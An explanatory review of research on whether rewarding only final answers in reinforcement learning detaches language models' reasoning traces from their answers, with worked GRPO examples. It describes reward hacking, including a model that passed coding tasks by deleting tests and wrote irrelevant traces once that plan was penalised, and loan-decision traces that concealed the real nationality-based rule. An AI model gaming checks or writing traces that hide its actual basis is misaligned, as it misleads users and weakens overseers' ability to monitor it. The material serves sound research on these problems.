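# Reasoning Detached from Answers When Training Rewards Only the Reference Answer

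## What a reward for matching a reference answer scores, and what it ignores

Developers train many large language models to write out some reasoning, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. They usually do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In the most common form of this training, the program scores only the final answer, by comparing it with a reference answer from the training data. The quality of the trace does not affect the score. Researchers therefore ask whether such training detaches the trace from the answer. Detachment can mean that the trace is missing, that it contradicts the answer, or that the answer does not depend on it.

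Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a fixed rule or checker to score the answer. A well-known model trained this way is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a reward with two parts, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. The tag reward depends only on format, so nonsense between the tags would earn it too. The team left the reasoning unconstrained because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. They also did not use neural reward models (networks that grade text) for reasoning tasks, because models in long training runs find ways to exploit such graders.

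The training rewarded correct answers, and accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces also grew longer, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which the reward did not penalise. For the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added a separate reward for the share of words in the target language and accepted a slight loss of performance.

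### Four ways to score an answer

Given a question q, the model first samples a trace z, then samples an answer a given both q and z. P(a* ∣ q, z) is the probability that the model gives the reference answer a* once it has written the trace. The question is still part of the model's input at that point.

The simplest reward is exact match: 1 if a = a*, and 0 otherwise. Real checkers for mathematics also accept equivalent answers, such as 1.6 when the reference is 8/5. Such a checker is much harder to write outside mathematics and code, since a correct answer in law or biology can take many forms. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, proposed VeriFree, a method that needs no checker. The model writes a trace, the training program appends the reference answer, and the reward is the probability that the model assigns to that answer, P(a* ∣ q,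 z).

This probability is the expected value of the exact-match reward. Suppose that after a certain trace the model would give the reference answer 30% of the time. If one answer is sampled and checked, the reward is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.3. VeriFree uses the 0.3 directly, which keeps the same average but reduces noise, because the reward no longer depends on which answer is sampled. The equality holds only if a single string counts as correct. If 8/5 and 1.6 are both right, the probability of "8/5" alone understates the model's chance of answering correctly.

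The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one unlikely token can make the whole product small. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean token probability instead. It gives the example of a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first probability to 0.05, a difference that a synonym in the reference could easily cause, multiplies the product by five but raises the mean only from about 0.54 to 0.55.

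| Reward | Definition | First token at 0.01 | First token at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if a = a*, else 0 | 1 in 0.63% of samples | 1 in 3.15% of samples |
| Probability | P(a* ∣ q, z) | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Mean per-token probability | average over the tokens of a* | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Log-probability | log P(a* ∣ q, z) | −5.07 | −3.46 |

Log-probability, the last row, is useful mainly for long answers. If a reference answer has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.90, the probability of the whole answer is about 7 in ten billion. A better trace that raises every token to 0.91 increases this to about 64 in ten billion. That difference is far too small to train on, but the log-probability rises from −21.1 to −18.9. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on short mathematical answers and long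 free-form ones. Only log-probability did well on both, and plain probability stalled on the long answers.

In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a log-probability reward by treating the trace as a latent variable, an intermediate step for which the data hold no correct value. They try to make the reference answer likely given the question, averaged over all the traces the model might write. The expected log-probability reward is a lower bound on the logarithm of that average. The two are equal if, for instance, the reference answer is equally likely after every possible trace. A model whose answers do not depend on its traces meets that condition, so the objective does not require the trace to affect the answer.

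Exact match depends only on a. The other three, called likelihood rewards, depend on z, but only through the probabilities of the reference tokens that follow it. A false or irrelevant trace therefore scores as well as a sound one if the reference answer is equally likely after both. In this sense, all four are outcome-only rewards.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

A reward has to become an instruction to change the model, and the algorithm that Guo and colleagues used for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of responses, 16 in their case. GRPO compares each response's reward r with the rewards of the rest of its group and computes an advantage:

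A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes tokens more likely if their response has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model keep the changes gradual.

For example, a model might write four responses to the question "Maya buys 4 packs of 6 pens and gives away 5 pens. How many are left?" An exact-match checker then scores them against the reference answer, 19.

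| Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 − 5 = 19 | 19 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 − 5 = 21 | 19 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 + 6 = 10, and 10 − 5 = 5 | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 − 5 = 19 | 24 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (As *OR Else* (2026) points out, the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. The version that divides by one less than the group size gives ±0.87 here, and the pattern stays the same.)

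GRPO applies a response's advantage to every token in it, including the reasoning trace. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) criticizes standard GRPO for treating all correct answers equally, whatever the quality of their reasoning. In the example, the false step "24 − 5 = 21" gets the same positive advantage as the correct derivation. The correct derivation also appears in the last response, where it gets an equally large negative advantage because the final answer is wrong. Across the group, the two effects on the correct derivation roughly cancel, while the false step is reinforced. If all four responses had answered 19, every advantage would have been zero, and training would have had no basis for preferring the better-argued ones.

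The group is contrived, but responses like its second one also occur in real training. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained models to answer questions about images. Their paper, *Prioritizing the Best*, shows a trace that derives X = −11 but ends with a boxed final answer of 10. The response earned full reward because 10 matched the reference.

Averaged over many samples, the reward favours sound arithmetic if the model's answer usually follows from its trace. A trace that reaches 21 will then usually lead the model to answer 21 and get no reward, while one that reaches 19 will usually lead to the rewarded answer, 19. But if the model can get to 19 from the question alone, the trace can end in 21 without reducing the reward.

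A likelihood reward, too, can separate good traces from bad ones only to the extent that the model's answer already depends on its trace. Suppose the model gives 19 a probability of 0.9 after the correct derivation. If its answers follow its traces, that probability might fall to 0.1 after the trace that ends in 21, so the false trace scores far worse. If it instead works out the answer from the question, the probability is 0.9 after either trace, and both traces score the same.

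### The mediated path and the direct path

A question can influence an answer along a mediated path, where the question shapes the trace and the trace shapes the answer, or along a direct path, where the question shapes the answer without passing through the written reasoning. People who say a model "reasons its way" to an answer usually mean the mediated path, and *FACT-E* (2026), a method for evaluating traces, models reasoning as a single line from question through trace to answer.

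A language model's architecture does not force its answer to depend on its reasoning trace. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) describes several possible causal structures. In a "causal chain", the trace alone determines the answer. In a "common cause" structure, the instruction produces both the trace and the answer, with no causal link between them. "Full connection" contains both routes, and language models generally have this structure because each new token can draw on everything before it. Depending on what it learns, a model can come to behave like any of the simpler structures. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) applies the same scheme to DeepSeek-R1 and describes the trace under a common cause as a post-hoc explanation.

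Causal mediation analysis is a standard way to apportion the influence, and *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applied it to reasoning traces. It splits the total effect of a change in the question into a direct effect and an indirect effect that runs through the trace. With Maya's pens, one could change 4 packs to 5, which makes the correct answer 25, and collect the model's trace for the new question. One would then give the model the original 4-pack question together with the 5-pack trace. An answer of 25 would mean that the trace determined the answer, and 19 would mean that the question did.

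A model's answer can depend partly on its reasoning trace. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) inserted hints into questions and estimated how much of their effect on the probability of the hinted answer passed through the trace and how much bypassed it. The traces carried part of the effect even when they never mentioned the hint, so reading a trace may not reveal every influence it carries.

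Outcome-only rewards give equal credit for success by either path. RLPR makes a partial attempt to separate the two. Yu, Ji and colleagues also compute the score of the reference answer without a trace, which roughly measures the direct path. They subtract this from the score with the trace and set any negative result to zero. The no-trace score is the same for every response to a given question, so the subtraction cancels out in an algorithm that already subtracts the group's mean, such as GRPO. Only the cut-off at zero still has an effect, which is to erase the differences among traces that do worse than no trace.

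### Three kinds of detachment

A missing trace is the easiest failure to see. The model answers the question about Maya's pens with only "19", or adds a phrase such as "Let me work this out" before it but shows no working. Kwiatkowski and colleagues observed something close to this under log-probability rewards, where the traces for long free-form answers shrank early in training and stayed very short. A short trace is a weaker sign of failure than a missing one, since "24 − 5 = 19" is short but contains most of what the question requires.

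A contradictory trace supports one answer but is followed by another. In a hypothetical example from Zhou and colleagues, the trace concludes that there are 7 apples, but the reference answer is 6. They suspect that log-probability training would reinforce such mismatches, because part of its update raises the probability of the reference answer at full strength after any trace, good or bad. In tests on models that reason about images, *CORA* (2026) found that when the trace and answer disagreed, the answer was correct more often than the trace's conclusion. This would be expected if the models had produced many of those answers directly from the input, without relying on the trace.

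A reasoning trace can look flawless even when the model doesn't use it to produce its answer. For example, a model might write "4 × 6 = 24, and 24 − 5 = 19" and answer 19, but it would have answered 19 whatever the trace contained. Reading the trace can't reveal this, so one has to cut it short (a truncation test) or alter its content (a perturbation test) and see whether the answer changes.

These failures need separate evidence because each can occur without the others. A model can leave its trace unused even when every step agrees with the answer. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* notes that a disconnected trace and answer are hard to identify from a response until they visibly conflict. A count of contradictions will therefore miss every disconnected trace that agrees with its answer. A contradiction also does not prove that the model used none of the trace. In the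 response that ends in 21, the model may have taken the 24 from its trace and done the last subtraction correctly on its own.

A model can also rely on a trace that is wrong. If it writes "24 − 5 = 21" and answers 21 because of it, the answer is mistaken but still depends on the trace. Errors can even cancel. A trace that says "4 × 6 = 25, and 25 − 6 = 19" reaches the reference answer through two mistakes, and the model may have relied on both. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports flawed traces that end in correct answers and interprets them as a sign that the model was exploiting a shortcut. A flawed trace does not by itself show whether the correct answer depended on it, though the shortcut interpretation may well be right in many cases.

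Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, similarly distinguish between whether the model uses a trace and whether an outsider can check it. A model may write a detailed, easily checked derivation that has no influence on its answer, or it may rely heavily on a trace too vague for any reader to follow. On matrix-manipulation puzzles, they saw accuracy improve while the traces collapsed into general plans or partial restatements of the task, which influenced the answer less and were harder to check.

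### Who relies on the trace

Training questions have reference answers, but a person who asks a model a new question has none, and often can check the answer only against the trace. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues say a legible trace helps people decide whether to trust an answer, find the error in a wrong one, and learn how to solve the problem. They also mention monitoring, in which people or programs read traces for signs of how a model is behaving. A trace the model didn't use to produce its answer is the worst case for all of these purposes except perhaps learning, because the reader checks the derivation and gains confidence in an answer that came from somewhere else.

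Detached reasoning matters more when there are few other ways to check the answer. A program can run code against tests, and a reader can substitute a solution back into its equation, without looking at any reasoning. Jia and colleagues consider an answer with contradictory reasoning behind it unacceptable in medical decision support, autonomous driving and scientific analysis. Likelihood rewards extend this kind of training to such areas. Zhou and colleagues designed theirs for fields such as healthcare, law and chemistry, which lack rules for checking answers.

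Mathematical proofs are a partial exception. Tang and colleagues use them as their main example of data that no simple automatic procedure can verify, and judging one may take an expert. But unlike a one-line drug dose recommendation, a proof contains its own argument, so an expert can examine that argument even if the trace before it is empty.

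## The view that outcome-only rewards let reasoning drift away from the answer

Some researchers argue that nothing in outcome-only training keeps a model's reasoning connected to its answers. The reward depends on the reasoning trace only through the answer that follows it. Training can also make the model better at answering from the question alone. Once the model does this well, sound and unsound traces earn almost the same reward, so training barely favours the sound ones. The model may then keep its writing habits whether or not they help.

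### How a useless habit can spread

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines what happens when two behaviours earn the same reward. The simulated model chooses among a few options, each with a score, and a higher score makes an option more likely. Each update changes an option's score in proportion to:

probability of the option × (reward of the option − average reward)

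Suppose a model answers correctly using its trace 20% of the time, answers correctly while ignoring its trace 30% of the time, and answers wrongly the other 50%. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.5, and the three scores change by +0.10, +0.15 and −0.25. Both kinds of correct answer become more common, but ignoring the trace gains more because it started out more common. Geodesic proved that, with smooth updates, the ratio between two equally rewarded options keeps growing in this way. When the updates used small random samples instead, even runs that started with the two options equally likely could end up strongly favouring either one.

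A habit can also spread because it happens to accompany success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For any fixed property of a written response, such as whether it contains a certain phrase, the equation reduces to:

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the amount of the trait in a response, and ω is the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Suppose there are four equally likely responses, two right and two wrong, and an update multiplies the probability of each right one by 1.4 and each wrong one by 0.6. If both right responses and one wrong one open with "Let me think carefully", the phrase goes from 75% of responses to 85%, even if it did nothing to produce the right answers. If only one right response and one wrong one open with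 it, the covariance is zero and the phrase stays at 50%.

Soubki and colleagues first checked this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. A trait that had no effect on the reward became more common if it appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones, and less common if the reverse was true. They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer in each prompt. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. It did not learn to do this when they were right 10% or 25% of the time.

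The arithmetic experiment is weaker support for the argument about traces, because the model wrote only the letter of its answer and there was no trace to detach. Following a suggestion that is usually right also earns reward, so it is a shortcut rather than a useless habit. The equation accounts for changes between two saved versions of a model but does not forecast later changes. Much of the wider debate still lacks such measurements, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) notes that qualitative arguments dominate discussion of why traits become more or less common.

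### Vestigial reasoning

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to reasoning traces. It compares reinforcement learning to evolution, which can leave animals with organs that no longer serve a purpose. Training makes whatever text came before a reward more likely, so a trace may keep passages that once accompanied right answers but the model does not use.

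The post's main example is a model that decides on loan applications and earns reward for approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. At first it approves some Canadians by chance after writing about their income or job, and training reinforces both the approvals and that text. The model can then learn the rule in two ways, which the post describes as racing each other. It can write that the applicant is Canadian and approve on that basis, or it can respond to the nationality directly when it answers. Once the direct route works equally well, writing the rule down earns no extra reward, and the model tends to keep whatever mix of habits it has by then. The post therefore recommends asking why a certain kind of trace was associated with high reward during training, instead of assuming that it helps the model.

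A commenter objected that useless reasoning would mostly disappear if training penalised long traces, provided that the reward otherwise depended only on outcomes and the test questions resembled the training ones. The post's author agreed that a length penalty would probably remove it, but pointed out that such a penalty is itself a reward on the trace.

One of the post's examples also falls outside outcome-only training. OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by deleting the tests. With an outcome-only reward, the model stated this plan openly and briefly. It wrote long, irrelevant attempts to solve the problem when training penalised traces that mentioned the plan, so those attempts are evidence about the effect of that penalty.

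### The loan-approval experiment

The loan experiment comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary write-up. The researchers used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and generated fictional applicants for a $5,000 loan, each with an age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The prompt told the model to judge whether the applicant was likely to repay, but the reference answer was "approve" for every Canadian and "reject" for every American. They trained the model with GRPO, giving up to 2 points for the correct recommendation, 0.5 for a valid one, 0.5 for using the reasoning and recommendation tags, and none for the content of the reasoning.

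The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases. Nationality never appeared as a reason in its traces. It was mentioned in 43.9% of them, compared with 42.8% before training, usually in a summary of the application. One applicant was a 65-year-old administrator whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. The deficit was described in the trace as a minor concern when the prompt listed him as Canadian, but as a serious risk when it listed him as American.

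The trained model could often follow the rule without a reasoning trace, but less reliably than with one. In a test for *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Andy Arditi forced it to give a recommendation immediately. Agreement with the rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6%, or to 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. Guessing would give about 50%, since half the applicants were Canadian. The post attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format, which is possible, but the test cannot separate that from a loss of useful reasoning.

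The original researchers ran a different test, on 1,200 traces that did not mention nationality. They kept each trace, switched the nationality in the prompt and asked for a new recommendation. About 85% of recommendations stayed the same, so the model usually followed the trace even when the rule now required the opposite answer. The two results are compatible because a model may be able to answer directly without a trace and still follow a trace when it has one. Nationality seems to have affected most decisions through the mediated path, by making the trace sound favourable or unfavourable.

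The experiment is therefore a poor example of an unused trace. The trace was present, it agreed with the recommendation, and the recommendation mostly depended on it. However, the trace omitted the actual rule. This omission is bad for anyone who reads traces to learn why a model made its decision, but it is a separate problem from the three kinds of detachment.

The researchers also tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. The model learned all of them except one that approved only applicants whose highest qualification was a high school degree. A second language model judged how often the traces used the relevant attribute as a reason, and these rates changed only modestly. They tended to rise if using the attribute had correlated with correct answers before training, and to fall if it had correlated with wrong ones.

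*Vestigial reasoning in RL* explains this pattern with two opposite rules about income. The untrained model, if it considers net income at all, treats a surplus as a reason to approve. This reasoning earns reward if the hidden rule is to approve applicants with a surplus. If the rule is to approve those with a deficit, traces that ignore or downplay income earn more reward, so training reinforces them.

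The results may not carry over to harder tasks. A one-attribute rule takes no intermediate steps to apply, so the model could easily learn to go straight from the input to the answer. The researchers used only one chat model, which its developers had already trained to behave acceptably, and that training may have made it less likely to cite nationality or gender openly.

### A theoretical bound on shortcuts

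Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, give the argument a mathematical form. They divide a question into a causal feature C, the logical structure that determines the correct answer, a shortcut feature S, such as a telltale phrase, and irrelevant noise. They then make two main assumptions:

- On the training questions, R ⊥ C ∣ S. Once one knows S, C gives no further information about the reward R.
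- S is much easier to learn than C. They measure difficulty by the number of examples needed to learn a feature from random initialization, meaning a network that has not yet learned anything.

Under these assumptions, a model can earn full reward with an internal representation Z that contains only the shortcut. In their notation, I(Z; C ∣ S) = 0, so Z holds no information about C beyond what S provides. They argue that training tends towards such a representation because it is easier to learn.

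A second result gives a minimum average error on new questions for a model that relies on the shortcut:

error ≥ (1 − η) × δ

Here η is the share of problem types on which the shortcut agrees with proper reasoning, and δ is the minimum average error on the rest. If η is 0.9 and δ is 0.5, the error is at least 0.05. More training questions of the same types do not lower this minimum, because they leave η unchanged. But the bound applies only to models that rely on the shortcut, so it cannot show that outcome-only training produces such models.

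The first assumption fits the loan task, where nationality alone determines the reward. It is harder to defend for a large, varied set of mathematics problems with numerical answers, because a surface feature would have to predict the right number almost as well as doing the mathematics would.

The second assumption has a different problem, which is that developers apply this training to models that have already learned from enormous amounts of text, not to randomly initialized ones. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, argue that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours from that earlier stage. If so, what is easy to learn depends on what the model can already do, which may include working step by step. Chen and colleagues depart from their own definition in their experiment, where they treat the usual order of arithmetic operations as a shortcut that takes almost no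 learning because the model already knows it.

Answering directly can also be harder to learn than reasoning. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on Multi-Step Reasoning* proves that, for a broad class of multi-step tasks, a model that goes straight to the answer needs exponentially more training examples than one that writes out the steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task in which a model must follow a chain of links to its end and cannot find the answer in one step. With suitable training data, an outcome-only reward leads to step-by-step reasoning on this task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result weakens when shortcuts are hard to learn or the proper method is comparatively simple.

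Even where both assumptions hold, the theorem applies to Z, the model's internal representation, not to the written trace. A model could rely on a shortcut and describe that shortcut in its trace, or work out the correct logic internally and write an irrelevant trace.

Chen and colleagues rewrote 472 mathematics problems with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. Qwen2.5-7B trained with outcome-level supervision scored 79.2% on the originals and 43.6% on the altered versions. With step-level supervision, it scored 81.1% and 73.4%. Step-level supervision did better, but without scores for the model before either kind of training, the comparison cannot show that outcome-level supervision caused the low score on the altered problems. The outcome-trained models often restated the new rule and then calculated by the old one, so their wrong answers may have followed from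 the calculations in their traces.

### Right answers from wrong methods

Whatever the cause, models commonly reach right answers by poor methods on hard problems. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined what they call solution hacking, where a model replaces the intended derivation with guessing, searching or recall. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the primes' size from the number's sixth root, then tested nearby numbers until a combination worked. This produced the correct answer but skipped the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

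Ren and colleagues used a panel of language models to judge solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test written by experts. On the harder problems, GPT-4.1 had the highest share of correct answers flagged, at 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, at 8.2%.

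These rates are approximate. The panel agreed with experts on 75.4% of the 300 solutions that both labelled. It missed 39% of the hacks that the experts found and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because the panel flagged fewer solutions overall than the experts did. But a rate may not be a lower bound for every model, particularly one with few hacks, because false alarms would make up more of its flagged solutions.

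Ren and colleagues suggest, "without claiming causality", that RLVR may encourage such shortcuts, because a guess that passes a check can earn reward and giving up cannot. One of their tests is consistent with this. When they told three models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer, the strictest instructions reduced accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, which suggests that the models had used many of the shortcuts where they would otherwise have given up.

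But the study did not compare any model before and after reinforcement learning, and newer versions mostly hacked less. The hacking rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. It fell from 50.3% in Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8. These figures give the conjecture little support, but they do not refute it, because successive versions differ in many ways.

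A trace can use the wrong method without being detached from the answer. In the prime-number problem, the outcome-only reward did not require the intended derivation, but the model appears to have found its answer through the search it wrote out, so it may still have depended on that text.

### Freedom to drift is not evidence of drift

The argument shows that an outcome-only reward can leave a language model free to stop using its trace, but not that language models do so. In Geodesic's model, training favours whichever of two equally rewarded behaviours is more common at the start. If the example had started with 30% of responses using the trace and 20% ignoring it, the same update would have favoured using it. Geodesic presents these models as aids to intuition, not as proof about language models.

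The rewards also have to be equal, or nearly so. If a model answers more accurately when it uses its trace, using the trace earns more reward, even though no one scores the reasoning. The argument is strongest for tasks like the loan decisions, where a single feature of the question determines the answer.

Drift also means a change, and the loan traces hardly changed in this respect, since they rarely if ever explained the model's decisions by nationality, even at the start of training. Showing drift would require comparing the same model at different points in training. For example, contradictions between trace and answer might become more common, or the model might score lower on Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), which Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues use to measure how much a model's answer probabilities change as they cut the trace short.

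## The view that rewarding right answers also strengthens right reasoning

Other researchers argue that rewarding right answers indirectly rewards right reasoning. If a model reaches the reference answer more often after a correct trace than after an incorrect one, correct traces earn more reward on average, and training makes them more common even if nobody grades the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this argument as a theorem about GRPO and tests it on mathematics problems.

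### The theorem

The theorem applies to one question at a time. A trace is correct if it sets out the necessary and accurate logic leading to the reference answer. Let p be the probability that the model writes a correct trace, α the probability of a right answer after a correct trace, and β the probability of a right answer after an incorrect one. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

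The main assumption is that α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues call this the "Logic Prior" because they expect a model's earlier training on text to have given it enough knowledge and logic to make the assumption true. They also assume that GRPO samples a large group of responses that includes both right and wrong answers.

The average reward is then:

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

A correct trace earns α on average and an incorrect one earns β. With σ for the standard deviation of the rewards, their expected GRPO advantages are:

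correct trace: (α − μ) / σ = (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

incorrect trace: (β − μ) / σ = −p(α − β) / σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative. On average, GRPO therefore makes correct traces more likely.

Suppose p is 0.4, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3. The average reward μ is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is the square root of μ(1 − μ), or about 0.498. A correct trace has an expected advantage of (0.9 − 0.54) / 0.498, or about +0.72, and an incorrect trace has one of (0.3 − 0.54) / 0.498, or about −0.48.

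The next table keeps p at 0.4 and changes the other two probabilities.

| α | β | Average reward | Advantage of a correct trace | Advantage of an incorrect trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.40 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.54 | +0.72 | −0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.87 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.62 | −0.25 | +0.16 |

When α equals β, training no longer favours correct traces. This happens if the model can answer from the question alone, so the theorem is least reassuring in the cases that worry people who expect reasoning to drift. Both sides accept the same arithmetic but disagree about how large the gap between α and β is on real training questions.

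In the last row, incorrect traces do better and GRPO reinforces them. Wen and colleagues accept that this can happen when a model has absorbed biases or factual errors that lead to right answers by chance. They suspect that such cases explain DeepSeek-R1-Zero's hard-to-read, mixed-language traces, though a simpler explanation would be that the reward ignored readability.

The theorem is also close to the hitchhiking argument of Soubki and colleagues, in which any trait that accompanies success becomes more common. Here the trait is the correctness of the trace, and its covariance with the reward is p(1 − p)(α − β). The same reasoning works for other traits, such as length. In an earlier version of the paper, Wen and colleagues (2025) replaced "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short", and concluded that traces will grow longer if long ones lead to right answers more often.

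### A correct trace is not necessarily a used one

The theorem does require the answer to depend somewhat on the trace at the start of training. Every response in the group answers the same question, so if the trace had no influence, right answers would be equally common after correct and incorrect traces. But the influence could come from a small part of the trace, such as a last line that states the result. The theorem also does not show that the influence will last through training.

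A simplified update shows why it might weaken. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each response by 1 plus a tenth of its advantage. With the numbers from the first example, every right answer has an advantage of +0.92 and every wrong one has −1.08, regardless of the trace.

| Response | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct trace, right answer | 0.360 | 0.393 |
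| Correct trace, wrong answer | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| Incorrect trace, right answer | 0.180 | 0.197 |
| Incorrect trace, wrong answer | 0.420 | 0.374 |

The share of correct traces rises from 0.40 to 0.43, as the theorem predicts. However, β also rises, from 0.30 to 0.34, because the update reinforces right answers that follow incorrect traces. The gap between α and β narrows from 0.60 to 0.57, so a right answer depends slightly less on a correct trace. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall as training removes errors and spurious correlations. This is possible, since what a model learns from one question can change how it handles others, but it is not part of the proof.

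In the table, two-thirds of the right answers have a correct trace both before and after the update, because right answers with and without a correct trace grew by the same factor. In this simplified setting, GRPO makes correct traces more common only by replacing wrong answers with right ones, so p cannot rise above two-thirds.

Even a model that always wrote correct traces might not use them to reach its answers. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) found that when models were trained to score image quality against human ratings, RLVR made their traces more useful but weakened their reliance on them. Some causal studies instead report a stronger link between trace and answer after RLVR.

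### Counting an answer only when its reasoning is right

Wen and colleagues responded to a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, who measured Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. RLVR improved accuracy on the first attempt, but the original model caught up when both models had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original model already contained all the correct reasoning, and that training only made it easier to sample.

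A model that makes many attempts also has many chances to guess. One problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) involved a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B, which had not yet undergone RLVR, wrongly assumed that the rhombus had to be a square and still got the right answer, 480. Such cases also occur after training. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) compared pairs of right-answer traces from a small GRPO-trained model on 126 problems and found differences in validity that checking the answer could not detect.

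Wen and colleagues therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the answer is right and a judge model also finds the reasoning correct. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, and four reach the right answer but only one of those four has correct reasoning. Five attempts picked at random have a 98% chance of including a right answer, but only a 50% chance of including the one with correct reasoning.

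They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by a variant of GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, checked each trace three times. The original model again caught up with the trained one on Pass@K and even overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, up to 1,024 attempts.

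The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which appeared too late to be in the original model's training data. It was small on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, where the original model could already reason correctly given enough attempts. Performance did not improve on Minerva, which contains many physics problems and free-form answers. A pair of 7-billion-parameter models also showed no clear gap on AIME at large K, but the starting model in that pair had already learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model.

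These results depend heavily on the judge. Running it three times reduces random mistakes but not consistent ones. The judge is also told to count missing steps as errors, so a model that learned to write out more of its working could score better without reasoning better. Wen and colleagues mention a related possibility, that the model learned to write traces in which this particular judge could find no error. But they also inspected difficult cases by hand, including some where the original model had right answers but no approved traces, and agreed with the judge that the errors were serious.

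### Does the share of sound reasoning rise during training?

Wen and colleagues repeated the training and saved the model at several points to see when the improvement appeared. The repeat run reached about 44% accuracy on first attempts, compared with more than 50% in the original. CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved within the first 20 steps. Among right answers to the training questions, the average share with correct traces rose steadily, a larger change than the simplified update above would produce.

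After 400 steps, the model got almost every attempt right on most of the questions it had fully learned, but the median share of those right answers with correct reasoning traces was still only about 0.7. GRPO could do no more for these questions, because when every answer in a group is right, every response has an advantage of zero.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found no rise. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a similar set of problems. Accuracy rose throughout training, but the share of right answers with flawed traces stayed at about 30%, as the simplified update predicts. The two studies used different starting models and different judges, so it is hard to say why only one found an improvement.

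Ding and colleagues also sorted questions by how often a model answered them correctly, and found fewer flawed traces on the questions it usually got right. They describe this as flaws diminishing as training progresses, but the comparison is between easier and harder questions. Their training run is better evidence of how flaws change over time.

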